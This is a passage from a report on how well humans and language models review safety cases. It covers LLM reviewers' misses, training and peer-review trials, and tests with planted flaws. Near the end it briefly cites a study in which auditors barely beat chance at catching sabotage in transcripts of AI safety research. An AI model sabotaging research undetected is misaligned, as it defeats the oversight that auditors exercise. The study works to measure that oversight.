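The last row is a reason to doubt that the model can replace a reviewer. The model was most informative when criticising an argument, but only moderately useful, so a detailed and confident review could still be of limited help. It was most useful for checking structure, which takes less domain knowledge than criticism. It therefore saved the most effort on the work for which reviewers are easiest to find.

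One of the cases concerned a pump that lets hospital patients control their own pain relief. Two of its claims accidentally shared the label G3: one about giving too much of the drug, which had no supporting evidence, and one about giving too little, which had plenty. DeepSeek-R1 correctly reported that the first claim lacked evidence. Gemini reported that both did, so a developer who trusted its answer would have looked for evidence that was already in the document. The models generally found at least half of the duplicated labels in a case but could not be relied on to find them all, which a short conventional program could have done every time.

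DeepSeek-R1 flagged a more interesting possible flaw in a case for software that predicts the movements of other road users. The case supported claims about both design and operation with the same test logs, which might not cover both. Checking this requires reading the logs, which the model did not have. The question is still sensible, and a reviewer should ask the same kind of question about the shuttle's brake trials. The models also raised false alarms about documents that the cases mentioned but the researchers could not supply.

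Each model scored every case for quality, and the models often disagreed. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, ranged from −0.16 to 0.15, where 1 is perfect agreement and about 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A company that asked several models to settle how good a case was would have found little consensus, though human reviewers disagree too, as Greenwell's two readers did.

The study can't show what proportion of real flaws the models caught, because nobody had a complete list of the flaws in these cases. The researchers could have got one by planting errors, as ABB does in its course for assessors. The ratings also depend on one person's judgement. All four models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, so the results are a poor guide to the much stronger models available at the end of 2026. A newer model might well catch every duplicated label and raise fewer false alarms,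 but it would still need the logs.

Other researchers are trying to automate the next step, judging whether the doubts a model raises are any good. In a 2024 experiment, two safety experts did this by hand. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) uses software instead, partly because experts' ratings are subjective, and tests the method on safety cases for a car's adaptive cruise control and for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. If the method worked well, it could save reviewers from reading hundreds of poor objections. But it would still take competent reviewers to show that the software's ratings matched the importance of the objections.

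### Dividing the work between a reviewer and a model

A model that misses many flaws can still help if it finds some that the reviewer would have missed. It can also make the reviewer worse. Siddique (2026) argues in *The Competence Shadow* that an engineer who starts from an AI system's analysis tends to think within its limits. The engineer spends time checking what the system found instead of looking for what it missed, and may doubt a hazard that the system did not mention. Managers who see a draft appear in minutes may allow less time for the whole job.

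Siddique writes about hazard analysis, but the same reasoning applies to review. Suppose a reviewer working alone would find 60% of the serious flaws in the shuttle's case, but a reviewer who reads the model's list first would find only 40% of the flaws the model missed. The table shows the total share of flaws found for models of varying quality.

| How they work | Model finds 30% of flaws | Model finds 60% of flaws |
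|---|---|---|
| Reviewer alone | 60% | 60% |
| Separately, then combine their lists | 72% | 84% |
| Reviewer reads the model's list first | 58% | 76% |

The company is slightly worse off when the reviewer reads the weaker model's list first than when there is no model. Siddique concludes that whether AI helps depends entirely on how people use it, not on how capable it is. The table only partly supports this. Working separately is better in both columns, but the stronger model improves the result even when the reviewer uses it badly.

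These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for safety case review. Some of Siddique's own figures are guesses, including an estimate that engineers spend 60% to 70% of their effort checking the AI system's output. The best evidence he cites comes from outside safety engineering. In an experiment with 758 consultants, those with AI help did 19 percentage points worse on work beyond the system's abilities.

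The middle row also depends on an assumption familiar from the shuttle's safety case, that the reviewer and the model miss problems independently. If both overlook the shared camera because the safety case never mentions it, combining their lists won't help. A model from the company under review may also share blind spots with the people who wrote the case or with the system the case describes.

It is sensible for reviewers to study the system and write down their own doubts before asking a model for more. Siddique's analysis favours this order, and Barrett and colleagues give human teams similar advice about reading a developer's analysis. Reviewers should not drop a doubt just because the model fails to mention it. Models can also take over clerical work, such as cross-referencing the case to a standard, with less risk to the reviewer's judgement.

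The reviewer would still need to understand machine learning. A model might generate two objections, that the shuttle's test images do not represent winter and that they contain too few pictures at one resolution. The reviewer would need to know that the first could stop the shuttle from running and that the second may not matter. They would also need to be able to ask for evidence that is not in the safety case, such as the wiring diagram, and recognise when the developer avoids the question.

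In *Understanding*, Bloomfield (2026) worries that automation will make it harder to tell whether a reviewer understands a system. A fluent report can make readers feel they understand the system, and people commonly overestimate how well they understand something until they have to explain it step by step. He proposes that everyone involved in a safety decision write a personal statement of what they understand, for others to challenge. It would cover how the system behaves, the evidence and assumptions, and the remaining risks and uncertainties.

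This is an early proposal, and Bloomfield has not yet tested whether such statements lead to better decisions. A language model could also write a convincing one in seconds, so the shuttle company would do better to question the reviewer in person, without a language model's help. It could ask how the detector and the emergency brake could fail together, what evidence bears on that risk, and what new fact would change the reviewer's mind.

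## Can reviewing be taught, or does it come only with experience?

Reviewers can take courses on safety cases from several organisations, but nobody seems to have published a test of whether those who do go on to find more flaws.

### What the courses teach

The University of York, where Kelly and others developed much of the modern method, has long taught system safety to working engineers. Adelard, a British consultancy that created another notation for safety arguments, offers an online introduction to structured assurance cases, a course on its own software, and a two-day course on medical devices. The introduction covers how to develop an assurance case, which is mainly an author's skill, though anyone who has written a safety argument has some idea where other writers will be tempted to skip a step.

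NASA's free educational series on assurance cases has a separate module on evaluating them. The series began in 2015 as lectures to staff of NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft. According to *Understanding Assurance Cases* (Holloway, 2020), a student who completes the evaluation module should be able to identify properties that a case should and should not have, list the steps for evaluating one, and suggest corrections for selected deficiencies. The module on creating cases expects students to create a simple one, but the aims of the evaluation module do not include reviewing a whole case, and a student could meet them all without finding a flaw that nobody had pointed out.

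Another free online module, on assurance cases for AI, ends by asking learners how confident they feel. A course could raise learners' confidence without making them more likely to notice a shared camera.

A better test would need few resources. A teacher could randomly assign half of a class of forty to review the shuttle's safety case before the course and the other half to review it afterward, then count the flaws each group found.

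### Experiments on safety judgements

Evidence about safety cases in general is thin. Habli and colleagues found little serious research on whether safety cases improve safety more than other uses of the same money and effort. The main investigation they discuss relied on earlier publications and on interviews with practitioners about their own experience. Accounts of successful projects were "little more than detailed anecdotes". They attribute the lack of research to the small number of public safety cases, companies' inability to share data, and a lack of funding. Experiments on whole projects are also very expensive, and few managers would pay engineers to assure the same aircraft twice by different methods.

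Hardly anyone has run an experiment on reviewing, although cost is less of an excuse here because twenty people can read the same safety case. Greenwell and colleagues used two readers to collect more fallacies rather than to compare the readers, and did not test any training. Hobbs tested experimentally whether notation influences the structure of a safety argument, which concerns writing rather than reviewing.

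In the nearest experiment, Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, recruited 12 experts from several European countries, all familiar with safety-related systems. The experts heard a 20-minute presentation about a safety function from a nuclear research project and estimated how likely it was to fail when needed. They estimated again after requesting more information individually, after hearing everything the others had been told, and after a group discussion.

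Three of the 12 were doubters who gave the system a very high failure rate. The other nine were about 90% confident that it would fail less than once in 100 demands. Their beliefs still implied an average failure rate of about one in 100, because a small chance that the system is much worse than expected raises the average considerably.

All 12 had access to the same information by the third round, so the split probably came from how they interpreted it. The experiment can't show who interpreted it better, because nobody knew the system's true failure rate. Measuring reviewers' accuracy requires a case with known flaws.

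### Teaching logic and statistics

Research on students suggests that people can learn the general skills a reviewer needs. In argument mapping, students draw the structure of an argument as a diagram, much as safety engineers do. Studies of university courses in argument mapping have reported gains of more than half a standard deviation on general reasoning tests over a term. Most of these studies did not assign students at random, so some of the gain may reflect who chose the course.

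Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986) tested statistical training more rigorously, using short laboratory sessions to teach people the law of large numbers, which explains why large samples are more reliable than small ones. Some people learned the rule itself and others learned it through worked examples. Both groups then reasoned statistically more often, and better, about everyday problems. People who learned from examples in one subject improved just as much in other subjects. In another experiment, students taking a statistics course showed some benefit even when an interviewer phoned them with questions about sport that seemed unconnected with the course.

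This is good evidence that a short course could help a reviewer judge the shuttle's 20,000 hours without an injury. But the problems in these experiments were only about a paragraph long. In a safety case, a reviewer may first have to notice that there is a statistical problem on page 140.

### Training people to review papers

The best evidence on teaching people to review long documents comes from peer review at scientific journals, where researchers look for faults in a paper before the journal publishes it. Like safety case reviewers, they read an argument written by someone who wants it accepted.

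*Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) reports a randomised trial at the BMJ, a general medical journal. One group of reviewers attended a workshop, another received a self-teaching package, and a third had no training. A later analysis, *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), gives the number of reviewers as 607. Over the course of the trial, the researchers sent every reviewer the same three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors of method planted in it.

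Before training, reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors. On the second paper, the two trained groups found 3.14 and 2.96, and the untrained group found 2.13. Training therefore helped reviewers find almost one more of the nine errors, but trained reviewers still missed about two-thirds. Six months after the training, there was no longer evidence of a benefit.

The trained reviewers also recommended rejection more often (92% and 84%, compared with 76%). This was sensible, since every test paper had nine major errors, but without any sound papers the trial could not show whether training would also make people reject sound work. A safety case reviewer who objected to everything would do well in such a trial but be very little use to the shuttle company.

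Reviewers most often noticed biased randomisation, a standard mistake in clinical trials. Schroter and colleagues warn editors not to expect reviewers to notice most major errors, particularly errors about a study's context. The summer images and dry tarmac in the shuttle's safety case are also errors about context, although the comparison is loose.

Other trials have been no more encouraging. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* combines ten randomised trials up to April 2022 and concludes that training may have little or no effect on the quality of reviews. *Effect of attendance at a training session on peer reviewer quality* covers experienced reviewers who chose to attend a workshop. The table summarises results for several approaches.

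| What reviewers received | Who or what the researchers studied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A workshop or self-teaching package | 607 BMJ reviewers | Almost one more major error found out of nine, with no clear benefit after six months |
| A four-hour workshop | Experienced reviewers and matched controls | No measurable change in editors' ratings |
| Individual feedback on their scoring | 41 grant reviewers | Little or no change in how far they agreed |
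| Emails reminding them to use a reporting checklist | 421 manuscripts | Manuscripts reported about 2 percentage points more of the required items |

Cochrane has little confidence in most of this evidence because the studies were small and left out important details. Most of the studies also relied on people's opinions of the reviews, and Cochrane is unsure whether these opinions measure quality properly. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four trials with 616 reviewers and found no effect on the quality of their reports, although results varied a lot between trials.

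All of this training was brief. Nobody would expect four hours of training to produce an independent safety assessor, and Schroter and colleagues called for research on longer courses. Journal reviewers are also usually unpaid, and those in the BMJ trial spent about two hours on each paper. A safety case reviewer may spend weeks on a case and can question the developer. The trials are good evidence that a one-day workshop won't help the shuttle's reviewer much, but they provide little evidence about the effects of a year of supervised work.

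### Telling reviewers how to read

Changing what readers look for may work better than teaching them to be careful in general. Software engineers have tested this by having people search documents for faults before anyone writes the program. In one experiment, some readers followed a scenario, a set of instructions for finding a particular kind of fault, while others used a general checklist or no set method.

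Readers with scenarios found a higher proportion of the faults, while those with the checklist did no better than those with no method. Professionals and graduate students gave almost identical results in the statistical tests. This helps anyone planning experiments on safety cases, because students are much easier to recruit. Not every later experiment has found the same advantage for scenarios.

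For the shuttle, a scenario might be to list everything that the detector and the emergency brake both depend on. Almost anyone who did this would find the camera, but a reader told to "check that the argument is complete" might miss it. However, somebody has to think of the scenario first, and a reader looking for shared parts may pay less attention to ice. A team would therefore need several scenarios and someone with enough domain knowledge to choose them.

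### What years of reviewing add

Like short courses, experience seems to do little to improve journal reviewing, although the entry requirements for many credentials assume that it does more. Callaham and Tercier (2007), in *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, surveyed 306 reviewers at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* about their backgrounds. Over four years, these reviewers wrote 2,856 reviews, which 32 editors scored from 1 to 5.

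Neither academic rank nor formal training in critical appraisal or statistics predicted better reviews. Reviewers at university-run hospitals wrote slightly better reviews, as did those who had finished their medical training less than ten years earlier. But all the background information together barely predicted review quality. Given one acceptable and one unacceptable review, the statistical model would have picked the acceptable one 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

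Callaham and Tercier also describe an earlier study of 420 manuscripts at the BMJ. Younger reviewers and those trained in epidemiology or statistics wrote better reviews, but these differences explained only 2% of the variation in quality.

The *Annals* had already stopped using people who regularly wrote poor reviews, and editors rated only 7% of the reviews in the study as unsatisfactory. Background might predict review quality better among people who haven't been screened this way, because they are likely to vary more, and the shuttle company would be choosing from such people. The scores also reflect editors' opinions of each review, not how many errors the reviewer missed.

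The same journal later followed its reviewers for 14 years. Most of them slowly got worse, according to *Performance of scientific peer reviewers* (2011), a summary from the European Association of Science Editors. Science News' *Peer review* reports Callaham's view that reviewers differ mainly in how fast they decline. Tiredness or competing work could explain the decline as well as a loss of ability could. The decline still counts against the idea that people improve at reviewing simply by doing more of it.

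Financial auditors are closer to safety assessors, since they are paid to audit and work under professional standards. Bonner and Lewis (1990) found that more experienced auditors did better on average, but specific knowledge and ability explained performance better than experience did. Two auditors with ten years' experience each may have done very different work in that time, and so may two safety assessors.

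### Why reviewers rarely find out what they missed

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had long disagreed about expert intuition, with Kahneman the more sceptical, but in a joint paper in 2009 they agreed on two conditions for trusting it. The expert's field must contain regular patterns, and the expert must have had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn them. Chess meets both conditions, because the same kinds of position recur and players soon find out when they have made a bad move. Long-range political forecasting meets neither very well. An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether their intuition can be trusted, because people can feel just as sure when they have had no chance to learn the patterns.

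Safety case review partly meets the first condition. Some flaws recur in many industries, such as backup systems that share a component and tests that cover only good conditions. The patterns are less stable for frontier AI, where a new model may behave differently from those a reviewer knows.

The second condition is a bigger problem. Suppose a reviewer approves the shuttle without noticing the shared camera, and its true injury rate is one per 50,000 hours, twice the claimed limit. At ten hours a day, the shuttle runs 3,650 hours a year. The table shows how long the reviewer might wait for evidence of the mistake.

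| True rate of serious injuries | Chance of five years without one | Average wait for the first |
|---|---|---|
| One per million hours, the engineers' goal | 98% | 274 years |
| One per 100,000 hours, the claimed limit | 83% | 27 years |
| One per 50,000 hours, with the shared camera | 69% | 14 years |
| One per 10,000 hours | 16% | Under 3 years |

A reviewer who wrongly approved the shuttle would therefore probably see five years without an injury. That record is only 1.4 times as likely if the shuttle meets the engineers' goal as it is if the shuttle has the shared camera, but the reviewer will naturally take it as a sign of good judgement and may repeat the mistake on the next case.

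An injury would not show whether the reviewer was right either. A shuttle exactly at the claimed limit still has a 17% chance of injuring someone within five years, so the reviewer might have been right and unlucky. The cause might also be something outside the safety case, such as a mechanic fitting the wrong brake pads. Working out what happened takes time. The Nimrod inquiry reported three years after the aircraft was lost, and many accidents are never investigated as thoroughly.

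Reviewers learn even less from rejections. If the reviewer rejects the shuttle, the company may add a second camera or cancel the project, and nobody learns whether the original design would have hurt anyone.

Reviewers do get prompt feedback on individual objections. The shuttle's developer can produce a wiring diagram the same afternoon that shows whether two systems share a camera. METR received similar feedback from Anthropic's private explanations. Kahneman and Klein accept that professionals may have good intuition for some parts of their job but not others. So a reviewer could become very good at knowing which documents to request.

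But this feedback covers only the objections a reviewer raises. Reviewers hear about a mistaken objection within days, sometimes in an irritated letter, but they may never hear about a flaw they missed. Over a career, this could teach them to object less, though nobody has tested whether it does.

### Which judgements deserve special weight

In *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, Rae and Alexander (2017) reviewed research from several fields to decide when to trust experts who estimate the risk of major accidents. They describe three advantages an expert might have: information that others lack, an understanding of the mechanism that produces the outcome, or general skill at forecasting. They conclude that expert judgement plausibly deserves special standing only where the mechanism is local and well understood.

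A brake engineer's opinion on stopping distances on ice meets that test. The physics is simple, the engineer can calculate the answer, and anyone can check it on a frozen car park. The same engineer's feeling that the whole shuttle will injure someone less than once in 100,000 hours does not meet it, because the injury rate depends on pedestrians, software, weather, maintenance and causes nobody has listed.

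Rae and Alexander go further in the highlights of their article, stating that expert risk estimates are no more accurate than other people's. This overstates the evidence. They cite a review of eight studies that compared experts with lay people, but none of the eight measured the accuracy of anyone's estimates. The experts did disagree with one another, so they can't all have been right, but they could still have been more accurate than the lay people.

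Their subject is also estimating risk, which is only part of a reviewer's job. A reviewer who finds the shared camera has established a fact about the wiring without estimating anything. So it is reasonable to trust an experienced reviewer's specific objections more than their overall sense that a case is sound. If the reviewer approves the shuttle, the company should ask for reasons that someone else can check.

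### What experience does teach

Many safety engineers would argue that reviewers can learn from experience without waiting for their own mistakes to come to light. Someone who has worked through ten accident reports knows that backups often share a power supply, that temporary repairs become permanent, and that the operating manual may describe a version nobody uses.

The objection gets some support from research on auditors and from the outside review of DeepMind's safety case. Libby and Frederick (1990) found that experienced auditors could suggest more errors that might explain an odd result in a company's accounts, and knew more about how often different errors occur.

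Experience also teaches reviewers to find gaps hidden in documents. Yu and colleagues use the term "industrial archaeology" for digging an argument out of a safety case that may run to hundreds of pages. An experienced reviewer may recognise that "the test programme was completed" does not mean that the system passed, or that a reference to an unpublished report is a reason to ask for the report. These patterns are regular, and the developer's reply provides feedback within days, so they meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions much better than the final verdict does.

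The objection is convincing about what a reviewer can learn, but less convincing about using years of experience to measure it. A newcomer can read fifty accident reports in a few months, while an assessor can spend twenty years on similar signalling projects and see very few kinds of failure. Reading alone may not be enough, as the results for garage mechanics in *Fault Trees* suggest. A good training programme would probably combine accident reports with repeated practice at finding gaps, and tell trainees soon afterwards what they had missed.

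Practice with feedback may not be enough to make someone a good reviewer. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), 25 auditors learned the correct answer after every audit but still did little better than chance overall. The sample was small, but a few rounds of practice did not clearly make them good at the task.

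### Supervised reviews

The simplest way to give trainees feedback is to have an experienced reviewer check their work, as ABB does with its provisional assessors. Trainees work on real cases and learn within days what the reviewer would have done differently.

The closest trial found no clear benefit from mentoring. A medical journal paired new reviewers with senior ones, who discussed each review with them by email or telephone before it was submitted. The researchers compared 24 reviewers who completed the scheme with 22 who had no mentor. The first three reviews scored about the same in both groups, at 3.5 and 3.4 out of 5, and the mentored reviewers improved no faster afterwards. With so few people, the trial could have missed a modest benefit. The mentors also advised remotely on a short document, whereas a safety case supervisor can sit beside a trainee who is tracing a claim to its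 test record.

Supervision is easy to apply to safety cases because many firms already practise it. Its main limit is that the trainee's work is judged against the supervisor's opinion, which may be wrong. If the supervisor has never thought about shared cameras, the trainee won't hear about them and may conclude that experienced reviewers don't worry about them. Both should therefore write down their objections before they discuss the case. Where their lists differ, they can check the wiring diagram or test log instead of deferring to the supervisor.

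### Second reviews of the same case

A second reviewer can find some of the problems the first one missed. Comparing the two reviewers' findings also gives a rough estimate of how many problems both missed, by a method biologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake.

In the third safety case that Greenwell and colleagues studied, reader A found ten fallacies and reader B found eight, with four in common. Reader A therefore caught half of the fallacies that B found. If A also caught half of all the fallacies in the case, there were about 20. Together the readers found 14, which leaves about six that neither noticed.

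This calculation assumes that A was as likely to catch a fallacy that B missed as one that B caught. In practice, both readers see the obvious flaws, so the true number missed is probably higher than the estimate. The calculation also can't identify the missing flaws, but it gives reviewers a prompt warning that their list is incomplete, which they rarely get. An estimate from a single case is very rough, so a firm would need to repeat the exercise on several cases before judging anyone by the results.

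Agreement is a weaker form of feedback. Two railway engineers might both accept the shuttle's camera results and be reassured by their agreement. Rae and Alexander treat agreement as necessary but not sufficient for accuracy, and they favour combining several experts' judgements by simple methods. Choosing a second reviewer from a different background would help, as would giving each reviewer a different scenario to follow.

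Comparing lists on paper may be better than comparing them in a meeting. In the software experiment, meetings produced no net gain in faults found, because groups lost about as many as they added. A person who is unsure about an objection may drop it when a senior colleague looks unimpressed.

Second reviews suit safety cases well because they train reviewers on real documents and also give the developer a better review. However, they take up the time of reviewers, who are scarce. A firm could save time by having the second person review only one branch of the argument, chosen after the first reviewer has finished so that nobody knows the choice in advance.

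### Tests with planted flaws

Only a test with known flaws can reveal what both the trainee and the supervisor miss. Nuclear plants already use such tests to qualify ultrasonic inspectors, who look for cracks in welds and pressure vessels from the echoes of sound sent through the metal. Like safety case reviewers, these inspectors may not learn of their mistakes for years, because a crack they overlook may cause no trouble until then.

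In a blind trial, the inspector examines test pieces containing flaws whose size and position only the examiners know. To qualify, the inspector has to find enough of the flaws without raising too many false alarms on sound metal. International exercises in the 1970s and 1980s showed that some accepted inspection procedures were unreliable, which strengthened the argument for testing what inspectors could find.

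The BMJ trial shows that the idea also works with documents. *Problems with Peer Review Shine a Light on Gaps in Scientific Training* proposes longer training programmes that include calibrating reviewers on test manuscripts. ABB's seeded project is the closest equivalent for safety cases.

An examiner would first need realistic material. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) could supply some of the flaws, since it sorts defeaters, which are doubts about a safety argument, into seven broad categories drawn from real cases. Its search of two decades of publications often found partial safety cases that mentioned no defeaters. The search ended with six safety arguments from ten papers, including the team's own work on small drones. An examiner would therefore probably have to persuade companies to release old cases with the confidential details removed.

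Marking a test of reviewers is harder than marking a test of ultrasonic inspectors. Experts may disagree about whether an argument is flawed, whereas everyone can agree that a steel block contains a crack 5 millimetres deep. The safety case used in the test may also have real flaws that the examiner doesn't know about. If a candidate finds one, a strict marking scheme would count it as a false alarm and penalise the candidate for a correct finding. At least two experts should judge unexpected objections, without knowing who raised them.

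One case is also too short a test. A candidate who finds six of ten planted flaws scores 60%, but the 95% confidence interval, by the Wilson method, is about 31% to 83%. Five cases with ten flaws each would narrow this to about 46% to 72%, if the flaws were independent. A single case can teach a trainee a lot, but it would be unfair to refuse someone a qualification based on the result.

Even a precise score may not predict how well someone does real work. Rae and Alexander describe a similar dispute about a method that tests experts on questions with known answers and gives more weight to the judgments of those who do well. Critics object that people may do well because they are good at expressing probabilities, not because they know the subject. Roger Cooke, who invented the method, replies that the questions measure calibration, meaning whether someone who claims to be 90% sure is right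 nine times in ten. After 25 years, it was still unsettled whether doing well on these questions carries over to questions whose answers are unknown. A planted-flaw test raises the same doubt, because people who know that a document contains mistakes may search it harder than they would in their normal work.

Examiners can reduce this problem by mixing test cases into normal work, as long as the reviewers agree in advance and nobody relies on the results for a real system. They can also include cases with no planted flaws. Candidates could state how confident they are in each objection, so the examiner can tell them whether they are too confident as well as what they missed.

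Of the three methods, planting flaws would be the hardest to set up but would give the clearest feedback. It would transfer best to checking arguments, statistics and common engineering mistakes, where experts can agree on the answers, and worst to new kinds of AI system, because an examiner can't plant a type of failure nobody has thought of yet.

The shuttle's safety case would make a good first exam paper, since its flaws include the dry tarmac, the shared camera and the 20,000 hours. The examiner should also prepare a second version in which the emergency brake has its own radar and can stop the shuttle without the camera. A candidate who makes the same objection to the brake in both versions has learned to distrust backups but has not checked whether each one depends on the camera.
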